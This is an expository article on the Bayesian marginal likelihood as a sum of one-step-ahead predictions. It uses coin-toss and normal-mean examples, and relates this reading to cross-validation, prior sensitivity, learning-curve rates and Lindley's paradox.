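# The log marginal likelihood as a sum of sequential predictions, and what its early terms show about generalisation

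## The marginal likelihood as a sum of one-step-ahead predictions

The marginal likelihood, sometimes called the evidence, is the probability a Bayesian model assigns to a whole data set, averaged over the prior distribution of its parameters. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers use it to compare models, favouring the one that assigns the observed data the higher probability. Its logarithm is exactly equal to the sum of the model's scores for predicting each observation from those before it, where each score is the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the observation that occurred.

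A Bayesian model combines a family of probability distributions for the data, which differ in the values of one or more unknown parameters, with a set of weights on those values. For a coin that may be biased, the parameter θ is the chance of heads, and each θ between 0 and 1 gives a probability to every possible sequence of tosses. The weights before any data are the prior, and the weights after the data are the posterior. Bayes' rule gives the posterior by multiplying each value's prior weight by the probability that value gives to the data, then rescaling so the weights sum to one.

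The log score of a prediction is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. A forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 0.8 scores ln 0.8, or −0.22, if it rains, and ln 0.2, or −1.61, if it stays dry. Higher scores are better. The log loss is the negative of the log score. Natural logarithms give the score in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. For measurements on a continuous scale, the score uses probability densities instead of probabilities, so it can be above zero.

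### From an integral to a sum

Write y₁, …, yₙ for the observations and p(θ) for the prior. The marginal likelihood is

p(y₁, …, yₙ) = ∫ p(y₁, …, yₙ | θ) p(θ) dθ.

The first factor under the integral is the likelihood, the probability of the data at one setting of the parameters. The integral is therefore an average of the likelihood weighted by the prior, which *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (Mattei, 2019) describes as the prior mean of the likelihood. Every parameter value counts in proportion to its prior weight, including those that fit the data badly.

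The sum follows from the definition of conditional probability. For two observations, p(y₁, y₂) = p(y₁) p(y₂ | y₁). A third observation multiplies this by p(y₃ | y₁, y₂), and so on to the last. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log p(y₁, …, yₙ) = log p(y₁) + log p(y₂ | y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

Each term on the right is the log probability the model gives to one observation after learning from those before it, so early terms are based on few observations and late terms on most of the data. The decomposition is exact and holds for any joint distribution, Bayesian or not. Conversely, any rule that turns the past into probabilities for the next outcome defines a distribution over whole sequences. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* makes this point by treating distributions as prediction strategies. Because of the decomposition, the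 model with the highest log marginal likelihood is also the best sequential predictor of the data under the log score, a consequence for model choice noted in *Models and Selection Criteria for Regression and Classification* (2013).

What a Bayesian model adds is a particular way of making each prediction. By the definition of conditional probability, the term for yᵢ is the logarithm of a ratio, the marginal likelihood of the first i observations over that of the first i − 1. Suppose that the observations are independent once θ is known. The numerator is then the integral of p(yᵢ | θ) p(y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁ | θ) p(θ). Dividing the last two factors by the denominator gives, by Bayes' rule, the posterior after i − 1 observations. Hence

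p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) = ∫ p(yᵢ | θ) p(θ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) dθ.

Each prediction averages over all parameter values, weighted by their posterior probability given the earlier data, rather than using only the best-fitting value. The first observation has no earlier data, so its prediction averages over the prior.

### Four tosses of a coin

A uniform prior gives equal weight to every θ from 0 to 1. With this prior, after h heads in m tosses, the posterior average probability of heads on the next toss is (h + 1)/(m + 2), a rule that Laplace advocated.

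Suppose the tosses come out HHTH. Before the first toss the probability of heads is 1/2. After one head it is 2/3. After two heads it is 3/4, which leaves 1/4 for the tail that follows. After two heads and a tail it is 3/5. The product of 1/2, 2/3, 1/4 and 3/5 is 1/20, and the four log scores of −0.69, −0.41, −1.39 and −0.51 add up to −3.00 nats, the logarithm of 1/20. The integral gives the same answer. A coin with parameter θ produces this sequence with probability θ³(1 − θ), and the average of this over the uniform prior is 1/4 − 1/5 = 1/20.

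A predictor that used the best-fitting parameter value at each step would fail on this sequence. After two heads the best fit is θ = 1, which assigns probability zero to a tail. When the tail comes, the log score is minus infinity, and the total stays at minus infinity whatever follows. The minimum description length tutorial works through this failure for the equivalent sequence of bits. The posterior after two heads favours heads but keeps weight on values of θ below 1, so the tail still had probability 1/4.

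Fitting one value to all four tosses after the fact errs in the other direction. The best fit, θ = 3/4, gives the sequence a probability of 27/256, about twice the marginal likelihood, but it is scored on the same tosses used to fit it. The sequential calculation predicts each toss using only the prior and the earlier tosses.

In most models, no single parameter value gives the same predictions as the posterior average. The coin is an exception for a single toss, because Laplace's rule gives the same prediction as a coin with θ set to (h + 1)/(m + 2), the value fitted to the data after adding one head and one tail. For measurements from a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance, the posterior average under the standard prior is a Student-t curve, which has heavier tails than any normal curve. In *Log predictive density score estimation in the presence of outliers*, Gustafsson and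 Villani (2026) approximated such an average, after five data points, with 100 random draws from the posterior. The approximation looked accurate near the centre of the curve but fell away too fast in the tails, because the draws missed the rare parameter values that make the tails heavy. An outlier's computed score can therefore be far worse than its exact score under the model.

### Why the order drops out of the total

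If the same three heads and one tail arrive in the order THHH, the predictive probabilities are 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 3/5, and their product is again 1/20. The other two orders give the same product.

| Order of tosses | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHHT | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 1/5 | 1/20 |
| HHTH | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 3/5 | 1/20 |
| HTHH | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 3/5 | 1/20 |
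| THHH | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 3/5 | 1/20 |
| Average log score | −0.693 | −0.752 | −0.765 | −0.785 | |

The individual terms depend on the order of the data. The single tail lowers the log marginal likelihood by 0.69 nats when it comes first and by 1.61 nats when it comes last, after three heads have made it less probable under the model. The total is the same in every order because θ³(1 − θ) depends only on the number of heads and tails. A model that gives the data the same joint probability in any order is called exchangeable. Every model that treats the observations as independent draws from one distribution with unknown parameters is exchangeable. A model of daily temperatures in which each day depends on the last is not, since shuffling the days would change their probability. Its log marginal likelihood is still a sum of log predictive probabilities, with each day predicted from the days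 before it.

Sequential scores do not in general stay the same when the records are reordered. *On Supervised Selection of Bayesian Networks* (Kontkanen, Silander and colleagues, 2013) splits each predictive term into a prediction of a record's features and a prediction of its class label, and keeps only the label part. The sum of the label parts depends on the order of the records, even though the full sum does not.

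The order of the observations is arbitrary for an exchangeable model, so it makes sense to average over all orders. Every order gives the same total, so the average total is still the log marginal likelihood. Averaging the scores at each position gives the last row of the table. Its entry for the third toss is the mean score for predicting one toss from two others, over every way of choosing them. Plotted against the number of observations already seen, these averages form the model's learning curve on the data set. Their sum, from no observations seen to n − 1, is the log marginal likelihood, which is therefore the area under the learning curve when each point is drawn as a bar of width one. Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, prove the identity in terms of cross-validation, which scores a model on data held out from its training.

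Over the four tosses, the learning curve falls slightly. Two different tosses picked from three heads and a tail match only half the time, so giving the first toss's outcome a higher probability when predicting the second gains nothing on average. With longer records, the curve rises. For 300 heads and 100 tails, the same model starts at −0.693 per toss and reaches −0.666 after one toss and −0.565 after 399. The log marginal likelihood of those 400 tosses is about −228 nats, an average of −0.570 per toss. That average is slightly below the curve's final height because it includes predictions made before the model had learned the bias.

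### Comparing two models

Statisticians compare two models using the Bayes factor, which is the ratio of their marginal likelihoods. Multiplying the prior odds between the models by the Bayes factor gives the odds after seeing the data. The log Bayes factor is also a sum over observations, and each observation adds the difference between the two models' log predictive terms. For exchangeable models, the log Bayes factor is the area between the two models' learning curves.

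A model that fixes θ at 1/2 gives any sequence of four tosses a probability of 1/16. The uniform-prior model gives HHTH and THHH a probability of 1/20 each, so the Bayes factor favours the fair-coin model by 1.25 to 1, or 0.22 nats, on either sequence. On HHTH, the uniform-prior model ties with the fair-coin model on the first toss, gains 0.29 nats on the second, loses 0.69 on the third and gains 0.18 on the fourth. On THHH, it ties on the first toss, loses 0.41 nats on the second, ties on the third and gains 0.18 on the fourth. After two tosses, an observer would therefore have preferred the uniform-prior model on HHTH and the fair-coin model on THHH, although both sequences end at the same Bayes factor. Over the 400 tosses, the uniform-prior model's log marginal likelihood is about 49 nats higher, because the fair-coin model's prediction never changes and its log loss is 0.693 nats on every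 toss.

### Where the sequential reading came from

Mattei traces the interpretation of the marginal likelihood as a forecasting record to the statistician A. Philip Dawid. In *Present Position and Potential Developments*, Dawid (1984) set out what he named the prequential approach, from "predictive" and "sequential". In this approach, a statistical method is judged by forecasting each observation from the earlier ones and comparing the forecast with the outcome. Any measure of loss can be used, and Kontkanen and colleagues explain that the marginal likelihood is the special case with log loss.

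In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (Vovk and Shafer, 2023), Dawid described how he came to this approach. Regular meetings between London physicians and statisticians, on how to make the best use of medical tests, led him to wonder how to check a probability forecast. He then turned to calibration, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and to meteorologists' work on scoring forecasts, which he thought more sensible than what statisticians were doing. He kept to one-step-ahead forecasts largely because the mathematics worked for them. Forecasts a week ahead reintroduced assumptions about the process behind the data that he wanted to avoid.

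The 1984 paper drew little interest at first. Shafer recalled colleagues asking how the idea could be fundamental when most statistical work is done on batches of observations. For exchangeable models, the mathematics above answers much of that objection, because the analyst can process a batch in any order, or average over all orders, without changing the total.

Jorma Rissanen, an information theorist, reached a similar result from data compression. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for an outcome to which the sender and receiver both gave probability p. If the sender encodes each symbol using a prediction from the earlier ones, the receiver, who has already decoded those, can compute the same prediction and read the symbol. The message length is then the accumulated log loss. The uniform-prior model needs about 4.3 bits for the four tosses above, and the fair-coin model needs 4. Rissanen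 (1986), in *Stochastic Complexity and Modeling*, proved a lower limit on the code length achievable with a given class of models, which also limits how well anyone can predict.

The sequential view has since spread to models whose likelihood nobody can write down. In *Prequential posteriors*, Sinha Roy, Everitt and colleagues (2025) weight the parameters of neural-network forecasting models by their accumulated one-step-ahead loss, and test the method on weather data. The method can recover the ordinary posterior when the loss is the log loss of a model with a known likelihood.

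Every predictive term in the log marginal likelihood has the same weight. The first prediction, which rests on the prior alone, counts as much as the last, which rests on nearly all the data. Fong and Holmes point out that a tenth of the terms come from predictions that use, on average, less than 5% of the available training data. Gustafsson and Villani note that in a time series the prior affects the first terms most, and describe the common practice of dropping them. Generalisation is how well the fully trained model will predict new data from the same source, which raises the question of whether its early predictions should count as much as the later ones.

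## Why the late terms resemble tests on held-out data

An analyst can estimate how well a model will predict new data by training it on part of the available data and scoring its predictions for the rest. The last predictive term, log p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁), does this for a single observation, scoring the model's prediction of yₙ after training on the other n − 1. When n is large, a model trained on n − 1 observations predicts almost exactly as it would if trained on all n. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi et al., 2022) therefore treats the final terms as clearly indicative of generalisation.

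### The last term and leave-one-out cross-validation

Across all orderings of the data, each observation takes the last place equally often. For an exchangeable model, the average last term is therefore

(1/n) [log p(y₁ | y₋₁) + … + log p(yₙ | y₋ₙ)],

where y₋ᵢ stands for the data without observation i. This is the score from leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each observation from all the others and averages the results. Multiplied by n, it estimates the total log score on n new observations. Like any predictive probability, each one here is a ratio of marginal likelihoods, p(y)/p(y₋ᵢ). Vehtari and Bockting (2026), in *When can we trust Bayesian cross-validation computation?*, estimate this ratio directly, which gives more accurate scores than refitting the model once for every hidden observation.

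In the earlier example, the record has 300 heads and 100 tails, and the prior is uniform. If the analyst hides one head, the model gives heads a probability of 300/401. If the analyst hides one tail, it gives tails a probability of 100/401. The average log score over all 400 choices of hidden toss is the leave-one-out score, −0.565 nats, which is the last point on the learning curve. If the coin's true chance of heads is 3/4, the model fitted to all 400 tosses gives heads a probability of 301/402, and its average log score on new tosses is −0.562 nats. The leave-one-out score is therefore within 0.003 nats of the average score on new tosses, which it estimates.

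### Every training-set size at once

Leave-p-out cross-validation hides p observations at a time. It predicts each hidden observation separately from the n − p that remain, then averages the log scores over the hidden observations and over every possible choice of which p to hide. Write S(p) for the result. Fong and Holmes proved that, for an exchangeable model,

log p(y₁, …, yₙ) = S(1) + S(2) + … + S(n).

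S(1) is the leave-one-out score. S(n) hides everything, so its predictions rest on the prior alone.

The proof uses a table with one row for each of the n! orderings of the data and one column for each position. Each entry is the predictive term at that position in that ordering. Every row sums to the log marginal likelihood, so the column averages, which are the points of the learning curve, also sum to it.

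An entry in column i depends on which i − 1 observations came earlier and which one comes next, but not on the order of the earlier ones. Each combination of a training set and a next observation appears in the same number of rows, (i − 1)!(n − i)!, so the column average is a plain average over all training sets of size i − 1 and all observations outside them, which is S(n − i + 1). The sum of the column averages therefore includes each S(p) once. Fong and Holmes give a second proof, by induction, which also shows that the first m column averages add up to the mean log marginal likelihood over all subsets of m observations.

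Two heads and a tail are enough to check the result by hand.

| Tosses hidden | Predictions under the uniform prior | Average log score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | With no training data, every toss has probability 1/2 | −0.693 |
| 2 | Trained on a head (two ways): head 2/3, tail 1/3. Trained on the tail: each head 1/3 | −0.868 |
| 1 | Trained on both heads: tail 1/4. Trained on a head and the tail (two ways): head 1/2 | −0.924 |
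| Sum | | −2.485 |

The integral gives the same answer, since the average of θ²(1 − θ) over the uniform prior is 1/12, and ln(1/12) is −2.485. There are seven ways to choose which of three tosses to hold out, and 2ⁿ − 1 ways for n observations. For 400 tosses that is more than 10¹²⁰ test sets, but a single integral still gives the total.

Only part of the sum resembles a test of the model trained on all the data, because the average training set contains just under half the data. For the 400 tosses, the first tenth of the terms are predictions based on 0 to 39 earlier tosses. The average is 19.5, or 4.9% of the record, which agrees with Fong and Holmes's figure of under 5%. The last tenth are based on 360 to 399 tosses. The difference matters little for this coin, because a model with one parameter learns quickly. The model's log marginal likelihood is −227.8 nats, and 400 times its leave-one-out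 score is −225.9.

Dropping the early terms matters more when the models differ in complexity. Fong and Holmes simulated 100 observations from a straight line plus noise and compared a constant, a line and a quadratic. With a prior variance of 1 on the slope and curvature, the line's log marginal likelihood was 2.6 nats above the constant's and 1.5 above the quadratic's. When they kept only the last ten terms, averaged them over orderings and scaled the result up to 100 observations, the line led the constant by 3.7 nats but the quadratic by only 0.16. After 90 observations, the estimate of the quadratic's extra coefficient is close to zero, so the quadratic predicts almost as well as the line. Late terms penalise a model for missing something real, but hardly at all for having an unnecessary parameter. This is reasonable if the aim is prediction, but it makes late terms weak evidence about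 which model is true.

### Conditions for the resemblance

In a single ordering, the last term scores only one observation. For the 400 tosses, the uniform-prior model's last term is −0.29 if the last toss is a head and −1.39 if it is a tail, while a model that fixes θ at 1/2 scores −0.69 either way. In the quarter of orderings that end in a tail, the last term favours the fair-coin model by 0.70 nats, although the uniform-prior model is better by 0.13 nats per toss on average. Fong and Holmes describe a more extreme case, a balanced record in which nearly all the zeros happen to come first. If 200 heads precede 200 tails, the uniform-prior model gives the first tail a probability of 1/202, a score of −5.3.

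Averaging over orderings removes the effect of the order, but the result still depends on which observations were sampled. In leave-one-out cross-validation, every observation helps to train the model that predicts each of the others, so the n scores are not independent. Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*, warn that the usual standard error is often too small as a result. They simulated 2,000 data sets of 128 observations each and compared pairs of linear regressions. When the two models predicted about equally well, the estimated difference between them had a strong negative correlation with the true difference. They conclude that leave-one-out cross-validation cannot reliably detect small differences from few observations. An analyst could therefore infer very little from the line's lead of 0.16 nats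 over the quadratic.

New data must also come from the same source as the old. Sivula and colleagues define performance as the score on another data set from the same mechanism, and do not consider shifts in the data. If someone swaps the coin for a fair one after toss 400, the model still gives heads a probability of 301/402, and its average score drops to −0.84, below the −0.69 it would have scored with no training. No one could have detected the change from the 400 terms.

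One classifier can be more accurate than another and still have a worse log score. Suppose the first is right 95% of the time but always gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.9999, while the second is right 90% of the time and gives its preferred answer 0.9. With two possible answers, the first averages −0.46 nats and the second −0.33, because each of the first classifier's mistakes scores −9.2 nats. Lotfi and colleagues found this pattern in image classifiers, where their largest convolutional networks were relatively accurate but had poor log scores. After they rescaled the networks' probabilities to reduce the overconfidence, log scores on held-out images tracked accuracy more closely.

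Kontkanen and colleagues tested the effect of the mismatch on 18 data sets, using half of each to choose features for a simple classifier and the other half to measure its accuracy. Choosing by marginal likelihood gave lower average accuracy than keeping every feature. Their marginal likelihood scored predictions of the features as well as the label, so it differed from accuracy both in which predictions it scored and in how it scored them. Including the features probably caused most of the drop in accuracy. Their sequential score for the label alone, averaged over ten orderings, gave the best results of all the methods they reported, even when they judged the methods by accuracy.

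### When the prior is tuned on the same data

A predictive term is a fair test only if the analyst fixed the prior without using the data. Many analysts instead choose some of the prior's settings by maximising the marginal likelihood, a practice known as empirical Bayes. If η denotes the chosen settings, the term for observation i is log p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, η). Because η depends on all n observations, including yᵢ, every term measures how well the model predicts an observation that was already used to choose the prior.

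As an extreme case with the coin, suppose the analyst considers priors that put all their weight on a single value of θ, and picks the value with the highest marginal likelihood. For HHTH that value is θ = 3/4, which gives a marginal likelihood of 27/256, the same as for the after-the-fact fit in the earlier example. The model now gives heads a probability of 3/4 on the first toss, but only because the analyst had already seen all four tosses. Lotfi and colleagues point out more generally that the likelihood of one model is always the marginal likelihood of another, so tuning can overfit either quantity.

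Their demonstration uses a Gaussian process, a prior over functions under which the values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. A mean function gives the expected value at each input, and a kernel gives the covariance between the values at any two inputs. With m for the vector of means at the training inputs and K for the covariance matrix including noise, the log marginal likelihood is

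log p(y) = −½ (y − m)ᵀK⁻¹(y − m) − ½ log |K| − (n/2) log 2π.

The first part rewards fit, and the second penalises a kernel that spreads probability over many different functions. The mean appears only in the first part, so a more flexible mean function is not penalised.

Lotfi and colleagues generated 100 evenly spaced points from a Gaussian process and trained two models on the first 50. One model had a constant mean, and the other used a small neural network as its mean function, with two hidden layers of 50 units and about 2,700 adjustable weights for 50 data points. They tuned the weights by maximising the marginal likelihood. The network fitted the mean closely to the training data, which gave the model a high marginal likelihood, but its predictions on the remaining 50 points were wrong and very confident. Those points lay beyond the training range, so they tested extrapolation as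 well as overfitting. However, the constant-mean model gave reasonable predictions with suitably wide uncertainty on the same points, so the tuned mean caused the other model's poor predictions.

Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, found the same problem without extrapolation. In deep kernel learning, a neural network transforms the inputs before they reach the kernel, and the analyst tunes its weights on the marginal likelihood. On five regression data sets, each split 20 times into training and test data, these models overfitted badly, in most cases worse than an ordinary neural network. A higher marginal likelihood did not mean better predictions. On a data set about power output, tuning on all the training data gave a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood of 0.57 nats per observation, while tuning on small random batches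 gave only 0.25. The model tuned on batches nevertheless had the better log score on test data. An ordinary Gaussian process with only a few tuned settings did about as well on test data as on training data, so the overfitting depends on how much the analyst tunes.

Researchers dispute the cause. Ober and colleagues argue that once the analyst has tuned the kernel's overall scale, the fit part equals −n/2 whatever the kernel. The network can then raise the marginal likelihood mainly by shrinking the penalty, which it does by making all the data points highly correlated. Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, reply that the best scale itself depends on how well the rest of the kernel fits the data, so fit still influences every other setting. They point out that ordinary Gaussian processes would otherwise tend to learn nearly straight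 lines, which they do not. But they accept that tuning can overfit when it ignores uncertainty about the settings, and this overfitting is enough to make the terms unreliable as tests.

One remedy, used by Ober and colleagues, is to give the network's weights a prior and average predictions over the posterior instead of choosing a single best set of weights. The weights then count as parameters, and each predictive term again depends only on earlier observations and a prior fixed in advance. On a small regression problem this removed the overfitting. On the task of predicting people's ages from photographs, an approximate version raised the average test log score to 0.42, from −4.74 for the best tuned result with the same batch size. On an image-classification task the gain was slight.

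Cross-validation can also expose the problem. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) recommends it as a final check on Gaussian processes, because it can reveal overfitting that comparisons of marginal likelihood miss. For this to work, the analyst must retune the prior for each split without the held-out observations. A leave-one-out score computed with settings tuned once on the full data has the same flaw as the marginal likelihood. Dropping the early terms does not help either, as Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge, because the prior was already tuned on the observations that the late terms score.

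## Why the first few terms can decide a comparison

The log Bayes factor is the difference between two models' log marginal likelihoods. If the models learn to make nearly the same predictions, their late terms almost cancel, and most of the log Bayes factor comes from the early terms, even though these make up a shrinking share of each log marginal likelihood as the data grow.

Let Δᵢ be model A's predictive term for observation i minus model B's. The log Bayes factor is then Δ₁ + … + Δₙ. The early terms dominate the comparison when a small fraction of the Δᵢ at the start of the sequence supplies more than half of this sum. They decide the comparison when dropping them would put the other model ahead.

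### Two priors for a normal mean

Suppose each observation comes from a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and variance 1, and the prior for μ is normal with mean 0 and variance t². One analyst sets t = 1 and another sets t = 100. After k observations with average ȳₖ, the posterior for μ is normal with mean mₖ = kt²ȳₖ/(1 + kt²) and variance t²/(1 + kt²). The prediction for the next observation is normal with the same mean and a variance of

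sₖ² = 1 + t²/(1 + kt²) = (1 + (k + 1)t²)/(1 + kt²).

The 1 is the noise in a single observation, and the rest is the remaining uncertainty about μ. The predictive term is therefore

−½ ln 2π − ½ ln sₖ² − (yₖ₊₁ − mₖ)²/(2sₖ²).

The constant is the same for both models. The middle part penalises wide predictions, because they spread their probability thinly. The last part penalises squared error, and this penalty is smaller when the prediction is wide.

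The n width penalties add up to ½ ln(1 + nt²), because the numerator of each sₖ² is the denominator of the next, so their product collapses to 1 + nt². For 100 observations, the total is 2.31 nats at t = 1 and 6.91 nats at t = 100.

| Observations already seen | Predictive variance, t = 1 | Predictive variance, t = 100 | Width cost, t = 1 | Width cost, t = 100 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
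| 0 | 2 | 10,001 | 0.347 | 4.605 | 4.259 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.000 | 0.203 | 0.347 | 0.144 |
| 2 | 1.333 | 1.500 | 0.144 | 0.203 | 0.059 |
| 9 | 1.1 | 1.111 | 0.048 | 0.053 | 0.005 |
| 99 | 1.0100 | 1.0101 | 0.00498 | 0.00503 | 0.00005 |
| All 100 terms | | | 2.308 | 6.908 | 4.600 |

The first term accounts for 4.26 nats of the 4.60-nat gap, although the two models make almost the same predictions by the end. The prior with t = 1 carries about as much information as one observation, so the model with the wide prior is about one observation behind. In each row after the first, its penalty for predictive width is about the same as the other model's in the row before. More data would not close the gap, which tends to ln 100, or 4.61 nats.

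At the first step, the squared-error term subtracts y₁²/4 from the log marginal likelihood under the narrow prior and almost nothing under the wide one. If the true mean is 1, y₁² averages 2, so this term favours the wide prior by 0.50 nats on average. After that, it averages almost exactly ½ nat per observation under either prior. The narrow prior's average lead is therefore 3.76 nats after one observation and 4.10 after all 100. The first term is under 4% of the wide-prior model's expected log marginal likelihood of −148.3 nats, but it accounts for 92% of the expected difference between the models.

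If both analysts stopped updating after 100 observations, their average log scores on new data would differ by 0.00005 nats, and they would need more than 80,000 new observations to build up another gap of 4.10 nats. The wide prior has the higher marginal likelihood only if the mean of the 100 observations is more than about 3.05 from zero, which is very improbable under the narrow prior.

Lotfi and colleagues describe the same penalty through the Occam factor, the width of the posterior divided by the width of the prior. In this model the ratio of standard deviations is 1/√(1 + nt²), and its logarithm is exactly minus the total penalty. Writing the penalty as a sum over the sequential predictions shows how much each prediction adds to it.

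### The general rate

The same pattern holds for a large class of models. A model is well-specified if some parameter setting matches the true source of the data, and misspecified otherwise. It is regular if different parameter values give different distributions and the expected log loss curves upwards in every direction around the true value. The excess loss of a prediction is its log loss minus that of the true distribution.

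Close to the true value, the expected excess loss is about half the squared error of the estimated parameters, in suitable units. After k observations, the error in each parameter has a variance of about 1/k, so each parameter adds about 1/(2k) to the loss and d parameters add about d/(2k). Aslan (2006), in *Asymptotically minimax Bayes predictive densities*, also derived the next term of the expansion. The leading term is d/(2k) for every smooth prior that gives positive density to the true value, and the choice of prior affects the loss only at order 1/k².

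Regret is a predictor's cumulative log loss minus that of a reference, here the true distribution. Since 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n is about ln n, the expected regret grows like (d/2) ln n. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) derives the same rate from the integral. After n observations, the posterior is concentrated within about 1/√n of the true value. The prior probability of that region is about n^(−d/2), and minus its logarithm is (d/2) ln n.

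Half of this growth occurs in the first √n observations, because ln √n is half of ln n. A regular model with 10 parameters has an expected regret of roughly 46 nats over 10,000 observations, and about 23 of those come from the first 100 observations, which are 1% of the data. The expected gap between two well-specified models with different numbers of parameters grows in the same way.

The prior's effect is concentrated even earlier. Its effect at step k is of order 1/k², and a sum of such terms converges, so the prior shifts the expected total by an amount that soon levels off. For the two priors above, the difference at step k is about 1/(2k²) for large k, and the total difference never exceeds ln 100.

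Later terms eventually decide the comparison when one of the models is misspecified. In *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2011) compare a model that fixes the mean at 0 with one that learns it. After k observations, the learning model's expected log loss is higher by about ½(1/k − μ²), where μ is the true mean. Over n observations this sums to about ½ ln n − nμ²/2. If μ is 0, only the logarithm remains, and early terms contribute much of it. If μ is not 0, nμ²/2 eventually exceeds the logarithm. With a true mean of 0.1, the learning model predicts better from about observation 100, but its total expected log loss stays higher until about observation 650.

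### Where the rate fails

The formula d/(2k) is undefined at k = 0 and unreliable until there are many more observations than parameters. In the normal example with t = 100 and a true mean of 1, the expected excess loss of the first prediction is 4.1 nats, which depends almost entirely on t. For a misspecified model, the excess loss cannot fall to zero, so the regret against the true distribution eventually grows in proportion to n.

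Models with infinitely many parameters also break the rule. *Predictability, complexity and learning* (Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, 2001) works out the case of learning a smooth density curve with no fixed formula. This is roughly like fitting a histogram whose number of bins grows with √n, so there are always new features to learn. The regret then grows like √n instead of ln n, and half of it accrues by observation n/4. For 10,000 observations, that is the first 2,500, compared with the first 100 for a regular model. The early terms still contribute a disproportionate share of the regret, but the imbalance is much milder.

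The parameter count is misleading in a singular model, such as a neural network. Different parameter settings can give the same predictions, so the best settings form a curve or surface instead of a single point. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) notes that the posterior of a singular model does not approach a normal distribution, so the usual approximation with its (d/2) ln n penalty is invalid.

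Sumio Watanabe, who developed the theory of these models, replaced d/2 with a number λ called the learning coefficient. It measures how quickly the prior share of nearly optimal settings shrinks as the standard tightens. If v(ε) is the prior probability of settings whose expected excess loss is at most ε, then for small ε

v(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (ln 1/ε)^(m − 1),

where c is a constant and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. The expected regret grows like λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n. The expected excess loss of each prediction is the increase in regret from one observation to the next, and *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) uses this relation to obtain a rate of λ/n.

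Levine's example has two parameters, a and b, each between −1 and 1, and an excess loss of a²b². Every point on either axis is optimal. With a uniform prior, 5.6% of the square has an excess loss of at most 0.0001. For the regular loss a² + b², the share is 0.008%, about 700 times smaller. The learning coefficient λ is ½ instead of d/2 = 1, where d is the number of parameters, and the multiplicity is 2. For 10,000 observations, the growing part of the regret is about 2.4 nats, while counting parameters would give 9.2. In general, λ is at most d/2 for models like this one, so counting parameters can overstate their regret. The theorem covers predictions averaged over the posterior, and Levine describes extending it to networks trained by gradient descent as an open question.

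### Whether every observation helps

These rates describe large samples and don't show whether each additional observation improves the expected prediction. In *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, Sellke and Yin (2025) proved that it does for several well-specified models that predict with the single best-fitting parameter value. The expected excess loss falls with every observation, once it is finite, for normal data with unknown variances and covariances, whether or not the mean is known, and for Gamma distributions with an unknown scale. They also showed that each observation improves the expected prediction by less than the one before. Variants of the AI model GPT-5.2 Pro found all the proofs, and Sellke and Yin checked them.

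Their formula shows how far the early losses can exceed the large-sample rate, d/(2k). For a normal distribution with known mean and unknown variance, the expected excess loss is infinite after one or two observations, because the fitted variance can be almost zero. It is 0.82 nats after three observations (d/(2k) gives 0.17), 0.36 after four (0.13) and 0.07 after ten (0.05). By 100 observations the two agree to within 4%.

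A similar result holds much more widely for predictions averaged over the posterior, but only on average over true values drawn from the prior. If the prior is correct, ignoring an earlier observation cannot improve the expected log score. In an exchangeable model, predicting the next observation while ignoring one of k earlier ones is equivalent to predicting it from k − 1 observations, so the expected score never falls as k grows.

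For a particular true value, the expected score can fall as data are added. With t = 1 and a true mean of exactly 0, the expected excess loss is 0.097 nats before any data, 0.119 after one observation and 0.102 after two. The loss rises at first because the prior was already centred on the truth and the first observation moves the prediction away from it. Improvement is even less assured when the model is misspecified, and Sellke and Yin cite simple examples in which predictions get worse in expectation with more data.

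### Flat priors and Lindley's paradox

An analyst who knows nothing about μ might give every value on the line the same density c. The total probability would be infinite for any positive c, and statisticians call such a prior improper. The first prediction then has density

∫ c p(y₁ | μ) dμ = c

for every y₁. Since c is arbitrary, so is the first predictive term, ln c. After one observation, however, the posterior is an ordinary normal distribution centred on y₁ with variance 1, and c has cancelled. Every later term has a definite value. Over 100 observations, the 99 later terms have a total width cost of 2.30 nats, the same as under the prior with t = 100.

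Llorente, Martino and colleagues (2022), in *On the safe use of prior densities for Bayesian model selection*, therefore accept improper priors for estimating parameters, provided the posterior is proper, but not for comparing marginal likelihoods. With more unknowns, more of the early terms are undefined. A single observation carries no information about the spread, so when the variance is unknown as well as the mean, the usual improper prior needs two distinct observations to give a proper posterior, as Berger and Pericchi (2004) show in *Training samples in objective Bayesian model selection*.

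Replacing the flat prior with a very wide proper one gives the first term a value, but that value depends on the arbitrary width t. Each tenfold increase in t lowers the first term by about 2.3 nats and barely affects the later terms. A wide enough prior therefore gives the model a lower marginal likelihood than any simpler model without the parameter. In Fong and Holmes's polynomial regression, a constant scored higher than the true straight line when the prior variance was 10,000.

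The best-known version is Lindley's paradox, named after a 1957 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley. The simpler model, or null, fixes μ at 0, and the alternative gives μ the normal prior with variance t². With z = √n ȳ, the null's lead in log marginal likelihood is

½ ln(1 + nt²) − (z²/2) · nt²/(1 + nt²).

The first part, the alternative's width penalty, grows without limit as t increases. The second part, its advantage in squared error, is at most z²/2.

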